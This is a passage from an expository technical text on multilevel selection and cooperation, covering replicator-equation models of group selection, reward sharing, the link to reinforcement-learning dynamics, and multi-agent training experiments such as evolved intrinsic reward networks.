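Because splits are rare, each group has time to become all cooperators or all defectors before the next split. The takeover therefore has two stages: the cooperator's descendants must fill their own group, and that group's descendants must then replace all the others. Suppose that a payoff difference of 1 changes the rate of reproduction by a small fraction δ. For large groups, a standard approximation puts the chance of success in the first stage at

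$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\delta c\,n}{2}\right)$$

since cooperators earn c less than the defectors around them. In the second stage, members of an all-cooperator group earn b − c more than members of an all-defector group, so the chance is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{\delta (b-c)\,m}{2}\right)$$

For small δ, the product exceeds 1/(nm) when m(b − c) is greater than nc, which gives Traulsen and Nowak's rule:

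$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation has the advantage as long as groups have fewer than twice as many members as there are groups. With twenty groups, the limit is 40 members, so cooperation has the advantage in groups of 20 but not in groups of 50. Larger groups also make cooperation harder in the linear public goods game, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of the fund. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, b and c don't change with group size, but a larger group gives defectors more rounds of reproduction in which to use their advantage before cooperators can fill the group.

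Migration makes the condition stricter. If a newborn sometimes moves to another group, the rule becomes

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m} + z$$

where z is the probability of migration divided by the probability q of a split. A defector that arrives among cooperators has a better chance of taking over than a cooperator that arrives among defectors, and migration gives both of them more opportunities. For twenty groups of 20, b/c has to exceed 2 without migration and 3 when migration is as likely as splitting, so a game with b = 3 and c = 1 is then right at the limit.

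The rule depends less on the details of births and deaths than the step-by-step description suggests. Lehmann and colleagues derived a nearly identical condition for a population whose adults all reproduce at once and then die, with the average number of migrants per group in place of z. They expect the same form to hold for many other life cycles, as long as whole groups compete against rivals they meet at random. If individuals instead compete with their neighbours for space, those who receive help may crowd out nearby cooperators, which can cancel some or all of the benefit.

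Biologists disagree about whether group selection is anything more than kin selection, in which helping spreads because those who receive help tend to carry the helper's genes. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when rb > c, where r measures relatedness. Gardner argues that the two theories divide the same covariance in different ways, and that the dispute between them was largely over nothing. Lehmann and colleagues support this view by deriving Traulsen and Nowak's rule from kin selection theory. When groups compete in that model, all the members of a group descend from one recent ancestor, so r is 1. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) accepts the equivalence only for models in which cooperating makes the same difference however many others cooperate. If an effort succeeds only when enough members join in, no meaningful definition of b and c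 makes Hamilton's rule right every time. *A simple model of group selection* (2014) presents a set of group selection models that can't all be translated into kin selection terms. Gardner responds to this kind of objection that the Price equation fits a straight line without assuming that the real relationship is straight, but van Veelen considers using a straight line the error. *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* points out that even a valid statistical equivalence doesn't identify causes, and *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) treats the two theories as complementary. Where both descriptions apply, they give the same condition for cooperation to spread.

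### Many large groups

Traulsen and Nowak's rule says whether selection favours cooperation, but not how much cooperation a population with mixed groups will have. Cooney and colleagues answer that with a model of infinitely many, infinitely large groups. It describes the population by a density f(t, x), which shows how common groups with a fraction x of cooperators are at time t. The density changes according to

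$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big[x(1-x)\big(\pi_D(x)-\pi_C(x)\big)f\Big] + \lambda f\,\big[G(x)-\bar G\big]$$

Here $\pi_C(x)$ and $\pi_D(x)$ are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in a group with a fraction x of cooperators, G(x) is that group's average payoff, and $\bar G$ is the average payoff in the whole population.

The first term on the right describes competition within groups. Every mixed group loses cooperators at the rate the replicator equation gives for a single group, so the whole density moves towards x = 0. This loss is slow in groups that are nearly all cooperators or nearly all defectors. The second term describes competition between groups, in which groups with above-average payoffs become more common and the rest become rarer.

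The between-group selection strength, λ, sets the weight of the second term. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, derives it from individual births and deaths. Within a group, an individual reproduces at a rate of 1 plus $w_I$ times its payoff, and the offspring replaces a random member. A group copies itself at a rate of Λ(1 + $w_G G$), and the copy replaces a random group. When there are many large groups, chance fluctuations average out and only one combination of these quantities matters, λ = Λ$w_G$/$w_I$. It rises if groups copy themselves more often or if their payoffs affect copying more strongly, and it falls if payoffs affect individual reproduction more strongly.

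Cooperation survives when λ is greater than

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,\big(\pi_D(1)-\pi_C(1)\big)}{G(1)-G(0)}$$

The bracket in the numerator is what an individual gains by defecting in a group of cooperators. The denominator is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. The initial-cohort exponent θ measures how rare highly cooperative groups are at the start. In Cooney and colleagues' example family of starting distributions, the share of groups with less than a fraction y of defectors is $y^\theta$. If θ is 1, all compositions are equally common and a tenth of the groups start with under 10 per cent defectors. If θ is 2, only a hundredth do.

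A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. When defectors are a tiny fraction of a group, that fraction grows exponentially at rate $a = \pi_D(1)-\pi_C(1)$, the individual's gain from defecting. A group that is still highly cooperative after a long time $t$ must therefore have started with a fraction of defectors below roughly $e^{-at}$, and the share of groups that did so is about $e^{-\theta a t}$. Over the same time, each of these groups multiplies by a factor of $e^{\lambda(G(1)-G(0))t}$ relative to all-defector groups. Cooperation lasts if cooperative groups multiply faster than defectors take them over, which requires $\lambda(G(1)-G(0)) > \theta a$.

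The same reasoning gives the population's long-run payoff. Once the population has settled down, highly cooperative groups must multiply just fast enough to replace those that defectors have taken over. They now compete against the average group, so the balance is λ(G(1) − $\bar G$) = θa, or

$$\bar G = G(1) - \frac{\theta}{\lambda}\big(\pi_D(1)-\pi_C(1)\big)$$

Below the threshold λ*, the payoff is G(0). Above it, substituting the formula for λ* shows that the payoff is a fraction 1 − λ*/λ of the way from G(0) to G(1).

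*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022) proves the threshold and the approach to a steady state for any smooth payoff functions, provided that defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group and that an all-cooperator group does better than an all-defector group. Earlier proofs covered only special payoffs for which the within-group equation has an explicit solution.

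### A worked example

Suppose members of a group meet in pairs, and a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 3. Then $\pi_C(x)$ is 3x − 1, $\pi_D(x)$ is 3x, and the group's average payoff is 2x. An individual gains 1 by defecting, while an all-cooperator group earns 2 more per member than an all-defector group. With θ = 1, the threshold λ* is 1/2.

| b | θ | λ* | Long-run payoff at λ = 0.6 | Long-run payoff at λ = 2 | Payoff if all cooperate |
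|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At λ = 0.6, just above λ*, cooperation survives, but only a sixth of the population cooperates on average, compared with three quarters at λ = 2. Cooperation therefore changes more gradually across λ* than across the self-interest level s* in the linear public goods game, where every agent should contribute everything as soon as its self-interest level falls below s*.

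Cooperation at λ = 0.6 is also easy to lose. It disappears once b falls from 3 to 2.67, a drop of one ninth, and by b = 2 the threshold λ* has doubled to 1. At λ = 2, cooperation survives until b has halved to 1.5. Multiplying b and c by the same number does not change λ*, which depends on b and c only through their ratio. The condition for cooperation can be written as b/c > 1 + θ/λ, which has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's rule, with θ/λ in place of n/m.

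Cooney and colleagues also combine group competition with mechanisms that support cooperation within a single group. Most of these, including reciprocity and an other-regarding weight F, lower the benefit required for cooperation, but networks can raise it. In a single group where each member interacts with k neighbours, and the neighbours of a member that dies compete to fill its place, cooperation requires b/c > k, so it is easiest when k is small. When groups also compete, such a network makes cooperation easier than random mixing does only if k > 2λ/θ, which means at least five neighbours when λ = 2 and θ = 1.

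### Why the starting distribution matters

In this model, a mixed group never becomes more cooperative, because there is no mutation or migration and selection within a group always favours defectors. Every group with some cooperators must therefore descend from a group that started with at least as many. The outcome depends on the few groups that start out most cooperative, so the average initial level of cooperation can be misleading.

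If all groups start with exactly 90 per cent cooperators, no group is better than any other, so selection between groups has no effect and cooperation dies out however large λ is. If the groups instead range evenly from no cooperators to all cooperators, the average is only 50 per cent, but cooperation survives in the worked example whenever λ exceeds 0.5. If even a small proportion of groups start with no defectors, any positive λ is enough to sustain cooperation, because defectors can never appear in those groups.

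Real starting distributions may not fit a single value of θ. Cooney and Mori show that the population may then never settle into a steady state. Cooperation still dies out when competition between groups is weak enough, and it persists when that competition exceeds a threshold that depends on the least favourable exponent consistent with the starting distribution.

Because the exponent θ doesn't change over time, the model predicts that if b falls to 2 for a while and then returns to 3, cooperation at λ = 0.6 will eventually return to its old level. Highly cooperative groups become extremely rare while b is low, but the model assumes infinitely many groups, so some always remain. In a finite population, the last of them could disappear, and restoring b wouldn't bring them back.

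### The limit set by the all-cooperator group

The formula for long-run average payoff subtracts a positive amount from G(1), the payoff of an all-cooperator group, so the population can never do better on average than such a group. This limit matters only when groups with a few defectors do better than all-cooperator groups, as happens in some games. Cooney cites experiments on yeast in which cooperators use energy to produce an enzyme that breaks down complex sugars, and cheaters eat the resulting simple sugars without producing the enzyme. Under some conditions, groups with both types grow best. Willis and colleagues similarly found that total reward in Externality Mushrooms was highest with one "defector" in the group.

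Cooney and colleagues represent such cases by adding an amount d to each cooperator's payoff when two cooperators meet. A negative d means that their efforts partly duplicate each other. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, a group's average payoff is 2x − 1.5x². It peaks at 0.67, when two thirds of the members cooperate, and falls to 0.5 when they all do. An individual now gains 2.5 by defecting in an all-cooperator group, so with θ = 1, λ must be above 5 to sustain cooperation.

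Even as λ, the relative strength of competition between groups, grows without limit, the average payoff rises only to 0.5, and almost all groups end up with about one third cooperators, half the proportion that would be best for them. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection.

This happens because defectors keep spreading within groups, so groups don't stay at the best mix and new ones have to keep arriving from closer to full cooperation. If the population's average payoff rose above 0.5, groups near full cooperation would be below average and would dwindle, eventually leaving none to replace the groups that move past the best mix. With the average at 0.5, groups between full cooperation and one third cooperators have above-average payoffs and become more common. Groups with fewer cooperators than that have below-average payoffs and become less common, so as defectors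 spread, groups accumulate around one third cooperators.

In the most extreme case, a group's payoff is highest when half its members cooperate and half defect. Because a quadratic payoff is symmetric about its peak, an all-cooperator group then earns the same as an all-defector group. This makes the denominator of λ* zero, and Cooney finds that no value of λ can sustain cooperation.

There is a related limit on how much cooperators should do for one another. Cooney and colleagues consider a game in which an individual that exerts effort e receives ẽ(A − e), where ẽ is its partner's effort and A is a constant. If everyone exerts the same effort, the payoff is highest at e = A/2. But higher effort by cooperators also makes defecting against them more profitable. For A = 10, θ = 1 and defectors that exert no effort, cooperators with an effort of 5 die out unless λ exceeds 1. At λ = 1, the highest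 long-run payoff is 12.5, with an effort of 2.5. At λ = 4, the best effort is 4, with a long-run payoff of 20, compared with 18.75 for an effort of 5. An effort of A/2 is best only in the limit of infinitely strong competition between groups.

### Contests between groups

In the model so far, how often a group is copied depends only on its own payoff. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) replace this with contests, a common assumption in research on human cultural evolution. Two groups chosen at random meet, one wins with a probability that depends on how cooperative each is, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

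They prove that defectors take over if competition between groups is weak enough. They also conjecture an exact threshold, which agrees well with their simulations. The rough calculation behind λ* suggests that an all-cooperator group's advantage over an all-defector group is now its chance of winning a contest between them minus its chance of losing, rather than a difference in payoff. This advantage can't exceed 1, so once cooperative groups win nearly every contest, making them even more productive barely helps cooperation.

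In games where groups do best with some defectors, Alexiou and Cooney's simulations and conjectured formulas both suggest that the average payoff still does not exceed that of an all-cooperator group, however strong the competition between groups.

Selection between groups sustains cooperation much more easily in a stag hunt, where a group of cooperators is already stable. Alexiou and Cooney show that full cooperation then takes over with any amount of competition between groups. Selection within groups maintains the cooperative groups, so selection between groups only has to spread them.

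### Groups with neighbours

All these models let every group compete with every other group and assume that cooperative groups do better than uncooperative ones. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, drop both assumptions. In their simulations, 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals form a ring, and each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Groups play a prisoner's dilemma against their two neighbours, in which a group's payoff is 2.5 times the neighbours' average level of cooperation, minus its own level. Cooperation is therefore a disadvantage both for an individual within its group and for a group among its neighbours, and it would die out if groups met at random.

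On the ring, whether cooperation survives depends on how one group replaces another. In one version, groups with high payoffs are more likely to split, and one half replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. Cooperation then disappears, even without selection within groups, because the groups with the highest payoffs tend to have cooperative neighbours and so mostly replace other cooperative groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* describes this problem and predicts that it will arise in all models where groups compete locally.

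Ispolatov and colleagues find that cooperation can persist even when groups compete only with their neighbours. It persists for a range of settings if the group that splits replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff. It also persists if a group dies and its more successful neighbour splits to fill the gap. Payoffs have to decide the outcome between neighbours, but they don't have to affect which group is chosen from the whole ring. When selection within groups is weak, cooperation is highest if the group that splits is chosen at random. Cooperation also persists in two dimensions. On a 50-by-50 grid with a benefit of 4.5, the average level of cooperation was 0.59, and it fell only to 0.51 when selection within groups became twice as strong.

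The way groups split also affects cooperation. In Ispolatov and colleagues' model, all the groups started out alike, with an average level of cooperation of about one half. From that start, cooperation would die out at any λ in Cooney and colleagues' model. But when a group splits, its two halves differ by chance, so each split creates new differences for selection to act on. Cooperation rose when Ispolatov and colleagues made the splits more uneven.

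## Is sharing rewards equivalent to selection between groups?

Cooperation can survive because agents share rewards or because cooperative groups outcompete other groups. Cooney and colleagues put both mechanisms into one model, which lets us compare them in the same units. In this model, the two mechanisms reinforce each other, but neither can replace the other.

### Three thresholds

Members of a large group meet in random pairs. A cooperator gives up c to give its partner b, and a defector gives nothing. Each member weights its own payoff by 1/(1 + F) and its partner's by F/(1 + F), which is the mixing formula for two agents. An agent then values the four possible outcomes as follows:

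| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c | (Fb − c)/(1 + F) |
| Agent defects | (b − Fc)/(1 + F) | 0 |

In either column, switching from cooperation to defection gains the agent

$$\frac{c-Fb}{1+F}$$

This is the temptation that remains after sharing. In a group with no rival groups, cooperation spreads only if this temptation is negative, which requires b/c to exceed 1/F.

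When groups compete, cooperation can survive a positive temptation. The threshold λ* is θ times the temptation, divided by the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. Sharing moves payoffs between partners without changing their sum, so that advantage is still b − c:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,(c-Fb)}{(1+F)(b-c)}$$

Setting λ > λ* and collecting the terms in b and c gives the condition on the game itself:

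$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{(1-F)\,\theta}{(1+F)\lambda + F\theta}$$

With F = 0 this becomes 1 + θ/λ, the rule for group selection alone. With λ = 0 it becomes 1/F, the rule for sharing alone.

Suppose that b/c = 2, F = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and θ = 1.

| Mechanism | Required b/c | Does cooperation survive at b/c = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing alone | 3.33 | No |
| Group selection alone | 3 | No |
| Both | 1.74 | Yes |

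If b = 2 and c = 1, sharing cuts the temptation from 1 to 0.31. This also lowers λ* from 1 to 0.31, below the actual λ of 0.5. About 38 per cent of the population then cooperates in the long run.

Part of this improvement comes from dividing by 1 + F, which rescales the weights to add up to 1. Counting the partner's benefit lowers the temptation from 1 to 0.4, and the rescaling lowers it further, to 0.31. Without the rescaling, the required b/c would be 1.88. Cooney (2019) obtains the same figure in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* for a different mechanism, in which agents meet a partner with their own strategy with probability 0.3 and a random partner otherwise. For a learning agent, the rescaling only slows the move towards defection, and an agent that normalises its own rewards would undo the rescaling. Experiments that test the combined threshold therefore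 have to control for learning speed.

### What each mechanism changes

The rule for sharing, Fb > c, has the same form as Hamilton's rule, rb > c. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* explains how a high enough relatedness r turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperating is the best choice. Kin selection and group selection also give the same condition in many models, so one could argue that sharing rewards is equivalent to selection between groups.

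But r and F measure different things. Relatedness, r, describes who interacts with whom. Van Veelen notes that kin selection always involves some departure from random matching, and Kramer and Meunier say that kin and multilevel selection are compatible because both need cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance. F describes what an agent's reward contains, and it works just as well when partners meet at random. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group selection, Martins and Nomura (2026) warn that translating one model into another does not establish that they make the same predictions or identify the same causes.

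Unlike selection between groups, sharing rewards can sustain cooperation in a group that has no rivals. With b = 2, c = 1 and no sharing, an isolated group falls from 90 to 10 per cent cooperators in 4.4 units of the model's time. The same fall takes 14.3 units at F = 0.3, and cooperation rises at any F above 0.5. Selection between groups does not reduce the temptation to defect within each group. It offsets the resulting loss of cooperators by copying successful groups, so cooperation starts to decay once the copying stops.

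The two mechanisms also lead to different outcomes when cooperators' efforts partly duplicate each other. In the earlier example with b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, group selection cannot raise the average payoff above 0.5, although a group with two thirds cooperators earns 0.67. Sharing can reach 0.67 because, at F = 1, an agent gains by cooperating exactly when more cooperation raises the group's payoff, so a single group settles at two thirds cooperators. With any F above 0.6, a single group with no competitors earns more than group selection could achieve at any strength.

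Sharing rewards can even raise the strength at which group selection begins to help. At F = 0.5, a single group in this game settles at 22 per cent cooperators with an average payoff of 0.37. Cooney and Mori note that other-regarding preferences can change the type of game like this, so that defecting is no longer always the better choice. All-cooperator groups then have to beat groups with 22 per cent cooperators instead of none, so their advantage is smaller. By Cooney's formula for such games, λ must exceed 9 before competition between groups adds anything, compared with 5 when nobody shares. The population is still better off with sharing at every λ, because it starts from 0.37 instead of zero.

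### From learning rules to the replicator equation

Whether any of this applies to trained agents depends on how closely learning resembles the replicator equation, which drives the within-group half of the model. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out a result that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 for a simple rule called cross-learning. An agent cooperates with probability p and receives payoffs between 0 and 1. After each round it raises the probability of the action it took, by an amount proportional to the payoff u:

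$$p(a) \leftarrow p(a) + \alpha\,u\,\big(1-p(a)\big)$$

The other action loses the same amount. Cooperating happens with probability p and raises p by $\alpha u_C(1-p)$, while defecting happens with probability 1 − p and lowers p by $\alpha u_D\,p$. The expected change is therefore

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(u_C-u_D)$$

This is the replicator equation, with an agent's probability of cooperating in place of a population's share of cooperators. As the step size α shrinks, random fluctuations average out and the agent's path approaches the equation's solution over any fixed stretch of time, but not necessarily in the long run.

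Other learning rules lead to similar equations. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* obtains the standard replicator equation when agents have perfect memory of past rewards, and a modified form when their memories fade. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised, continuous-time version of PPO, the algorithm that Willis and colleagues used, follows a replicator equation separately in each state. An action's expected return takes the place of fitness, but the agent has only an estimate of that return from a second network, called the critic. If an apple-picker's critic has not learned that stripping a patch leaves fewer apples for later, the agent will move towards stripping patches, whatever the true payoffs are.

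These results cover only the half of the multilevel model that describes how agents change within a group. They also give a separate equation for each agent, coupled to the others, whereas the evolutionary model uses a single share of cooperators for the whole group. Nothing in them corresponds to the λ term, because ordinary training has no step at which a successful group's policies replace another group's unless the designer adds one.

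### Where the link breaks

The policy networks in common use compute a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how a policy-gradient update changes the scores, and the result has the form of the replicator equation. But it applies to the scores, not the probabilities. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the probabilities then change by an expression with an extra factor of the action's own probability. With two actions, and with Δ for the advantage of cooperating, the two rules are:

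$$\text{replicator: }\ \dot p = p(1-p)\,\Delta \qquad\quad \text{softmax gradient: }\ \dot p = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

If a change in the reward mix gives cooperating an advantage of 1, agents that have learned to cooperate only 1 per cent of the time take 4.6 time units to reach 50 per cent under the replicator equation and 54 under the softmax gradient. If they start at 0.1 per cent, they take 6.9 units under the replicator equation and 506 under the softmax gradient. The more settled a habit is, the longer it persists after the incentive that produced it has gone, whether the habit is cooperation or defection.

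Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails afterwards. When the learner also has a third action that always loses, the softmax learner falls behind the best fixed choice by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. A rule that follows the replicator equation falls behind by only a constant amount. They fix the problem with a one-line change to the update that skips the softmax step. The changed rule adapted faster in poker variants and in games whose rewards changed during training.

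The extra factor also undermines the formula for λ*, which assumes that rare defection grows exponentially inside a cooperative group. It grows far more slowly under the softmax gradient. The share of groups that stay highly cooperative then shrinks only as a power of time, while their numbers still multiply exponentially relative to uncooperative groups. By the rough reasoning that explained λ*, any competition between groups would eventually be enough to favor cooperation.

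Exploration pushes the other way, because it keeps reintroducing defection. In Boltzmann Q-learning, an agent picks actions by a softmax of their estimated values, and a temperature τ sets how much it explores. Garrido-Merchán gives the continuous-time limit as the replicator equation plus a term that pulls all actions towards equal probability, much as mutation does in evolution. The limit is exact for a version that updates the values of all actions at once, and approximate for plain Q-learning. In the game with b = 2 and c = 1, agents come to rest at these rates of cooperation:

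| F | Temptation | Little exploration (τ = 0.05) | Much exploration (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 5% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.13 | 92% | 56% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 100% | 73% |

The threshold around F = 0.5 is sharp when agents explore little, but becomes gradual when they explore a lot. With that much exploration, even fully collective agents defect a quarter of the time. No group stays free of defection, so the starting distribution near full cooperation, which θ describes, no longer determines the outcome.

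When a game has two stable outcomes, learners that explore can also settle on a different one from competing groups. Garrido-Merchán analyses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Agents that explore a little both hunt hares over 99.9 per cent of the time, because a partner's mistake lowers a stag hunter's reward by 3 but doesn't affect a hare hunter's. In the multilevel model, by contrast, any competition between groups leads to stag hunting, provided that some groups start out cooperative enough. If the learners share rewards under the two-agent mixing formula, exploration favours stag hunting when F is above 1/3, although a hunter whose partner hunts hares would still do better to hunt hares.

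Deep networks weaken the link further, because the derivations treat the action probabilities in each state as separate quantities. A network computes all of them from the same parameters, so an update that increases restraint in one patch of apples may change behaviour in every other patch. Hennes and colleagues' method extends the replicator equation to networks, but its convergence guarantee holds for the tabular case, and the evidence for networks is experimental.

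Designers sometimes go further and train all the agents in a group as copies of one network. Selection within a group requires members that differ, and copies differ only in what they observe and which actions they sample, so no defecting type can spread among them. The shared policy can still move towards defection, because an update that credits each action only with the acting agent's own reward reinforces defection, which earns the individual agent more. If the update credits every action with everyone's rewards, it amounts to training on a collective reward. In both cases, the share of cooperators in a group doesn't have the same meaning as in the evolutionary model.

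### Predictions for trained agents

The models still yield predictions that experiments can check. The effect of group size needs a version with finite groups, since λ* assumes infinitely large ones. Cooney and colleagues consider m groups of n members, each of which becomes all cooperators or all defectors before groups compete. Let W be how strongly payoffs affect the copying of groups relative to the reproduction of individuals. With shared payoffs, a lone cooperator is likelier to take over than a lone defector if

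$$W > \frac{n-1}{m-1}\cdot\frac{c-Fb}{(1+F)(b-c)}$$

(The published formula has m − 2 where this one has m − 1, but the product it is derived from has m − 1 factors.) With twenty groups, W = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation has the advantage in groups of up to 19 members without sharing and up to 62 at F = 0.3.

The table's middle column follows mathematically from the models. The right-hand column is conjecture, because trained agents violate at least one of the models' assumptions.

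| Prediction | Derived for the models | Conjectured for trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the mix | At b/c = 2, cooperation needs F above 0.5 in a single group, and above 0.2 if groups compete with λ = 0.5 and θ = 1 | Cooperation rises steeply over a narrow range of F, which exploration widens and group competition shifts downwards |
| Dependence on starting policies | Under group selection, λ* rises with θ. Under sharing alone, the start doesn't matter in this game | With group selection, a few highly cooperative groups at the start matter more than a high average |
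| Harm from larger groups | The required W grows with n − 1 | Larger groups need stronger group selection, even at a fixed F |
| Harm from mixing members | Migration raises the b/c that group selection requires | Moving agents between groups during training weakens cooperation that depends on group selection |
| Gains from combining | Two mechanisms that each fail alone can succeed together | Moderate sharing plus moderate group selection beats either one at the same strength |

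Slow learning could produce results that look like the second prediction. Agents that start out cooperative may stay that way for a long time because softmax policies change slowly when one action's probability is close to 1, so an experiment has to run long enough to distinguish stable cooperation from a slow decline.

Mixing members between groups is the best test of which mechanism is at work. Martins and Nomura list low migration as a classical condition for group selection, whereas sharing above the threshold should keep working however much the groups are reshuffled, as long as every agent keeps the same F. The test requires agents that can work with new partners, since a reshuffled group may also fail because its members had learned different roles.

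To test the last prediction, an experimenter would choose strengths at which each mechanism fails alone, then run four conditions: neither mechanism, each one separately, and both together. Alexiou and Cooney cite experiments and simulations that found the predicted pattern for group selection combined with direct reciprocity, where individuals repay their partners' past behaviour. Reward sharing may behave differently in small populations. Cooney and Mori leave open how far the results for infinitely many groups apply to a finite number, and a training run is unlikely to have more than a few dozen groups.

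## Does building group selection into training produce cooperation?

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) added a form of group selection to reinforcement learning that copied successful reward functions rather than whole groups. The agents cooperated in two games where selfish learners do badly. It is less clear which part of the design produced the cooperation, because it combined selection on group results with a shared reward function, which also grouped similar agents together.

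### Evolving a shared reward function

Each agent in Wang and colleagues' system has two neural networks. A policy network chooses actions, and a much smaller reward network adds an "intrinsic" reward to what the agent earns in the game. Agent i learns from

$$r_i' = r_i + \mathbf{v}^{\top}\max\big(0,\ \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists the recent rewards of all five players, with agent i's own first. These fade by 2.5 per cent per time step, so an apple loses half its weight after about 27 steps. Learning doesn't change the reward network's parameters W, v and b. Only evolution does, in a cycle that runs alongside the learning:

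1. The program draws five policy networks from a population of 50, and one reward network from a separate population. All five agents use that reward network.
2. The agents play an episode of 1,000 steps, and each policy network learns from its own modified reward.
3. Each policy network gets a score based on its own agent's return in the game, leaving out the intrinsic reward. The reward network's score is based on the total return of all five agents. Both scores are running averages over many episodes.
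4. After an initial period of four million steps, high-scoring networks begin to replace low-scoring ones in their own population, with small random changes to the reward parameters.

Selection on policies therefore favours whatever benefits the individual, while selection on reward networks favours whatever benefits the group. The two games were five-player versions of Clean Up and Harvest, which is similar to the apple game. In both, an agent could also give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, which let it punish free-riders.

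Wang and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones in which agents had no reward network, or each had its own, which evolved according to that agent's return. They also tried matching agents with others of similar cooperativeness. In Clean Up, they ranked agents by the time they spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average.

| Matching | Reward network | Clean Up, group return | Harvest, group return |
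|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| By cooperativeness | None | Same as above | Same as above |
| Random | One per agent | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | As high as in the row above | As high as in the row above |

In Harvest, the group gets a return of 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues report the higher returns only as learning curves. The shared networks did as well as a reward that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand in 2018 to make agents averse to unequal outcomes.

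Returns were generally lower and less stable when the reward network used the rewards that agents expected in future instead of those they had recently received. Such a network is useful only after agents have learned to make good predictions.

### Which part did the work?

Matching agents by cooperativeness did not help without a reward network, probably because every policy kept learning from its own apples, which pushed it back towards selfishness whoever its partners were. A reward network's parameters stay fixed while the policies learn, so evolution can accumulate changes in them.

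Evolving reward networks wasn't enough to produce high cooperation either. When each agent had its own network and was matched at random, an agent with a generous network helped four others whose networks might be selfish, and evolution favoured the selfish networks. Matching agents by cooperativeness solved this problem even though evolution still scored each agent on its own return, so high cooperation didn't require an explicit group score.

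Sharing one reward network among all five agents in an episode solves the same problem in a different way. A network that promotes generosity is always grouped only with copies of itself, even though the policies are matched at random.

Sharing a reward network also makes the group score almost redundant. The average return of a shared network's five users is one fifth of the group's total, so ranking the networks by their users' average return would give the same order. A more informative test, which Wang and colleagues didn't run, would give each agent its own reward network and score that network on the group's total. A selfish network would then score no better than its generous partners in the same episode, but each score would depend largely on the other four networks.

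Both successful designs combined a reward function that could evolve with a way of matching similar agents. The results don't show that selecting groups adds anything beyond this matching. The designs can still be described as selection between groups, because matching makes groups differ, which increases the between-group part of the Price equation.

In Clean Up, one of the two units in the evolved reward network had almost no influence. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is much like having a positive other-regarding weight F. In Harvest, the two units evolved large weights of opposite sign. Such a network can reward an agent when the others do well but penalise it when they take too much, which no single value of F can do.

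Their system also differs from standard multilevel selection because policies constantly change partners and reward networks. Cooperation survived this reshuffling, which would be expected if it depends on what agents share within an episode. All five agents in an episode had the same reward function and perfect information about one another's rewards.

### Scoring a group by its weakest member

Group selection needs a measure of how well a group is doing, such as its total score. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, compared the mean, minimum and maximum. Four agents collect food, and each then receives the same one of these group scores. The results date back to a 2022 preprint, *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*.

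Suppose the four agents collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 pieces of food. If the first agent gives ten pieces to the last, the minimum rises from 10 to 20, the maximum falls from 40 to 30, and the mean stays at 25. Scoring the group by its minimum therefore rewards helping the weakest member, while scoring it by its maximum discourages the gift. The mean does not depend on how the agents divide the food.

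Schossau and colleagues tested the three scores with two training methods, repeating each experiment 40 times:

- A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 100 small neural networks for 50,000 generations. The groups consisted either of four clones or of four agents drawn at random. The agents foraged in a room of 16 by 16 tiles, where they could also hand over food and signal with beeps.
- Q-learning trained agents on a smaller grid of 8 by 8 tiles. Either one central policy controlled all four agents, choosing among the 256 combinations of their moves, or each agent had its own policy.

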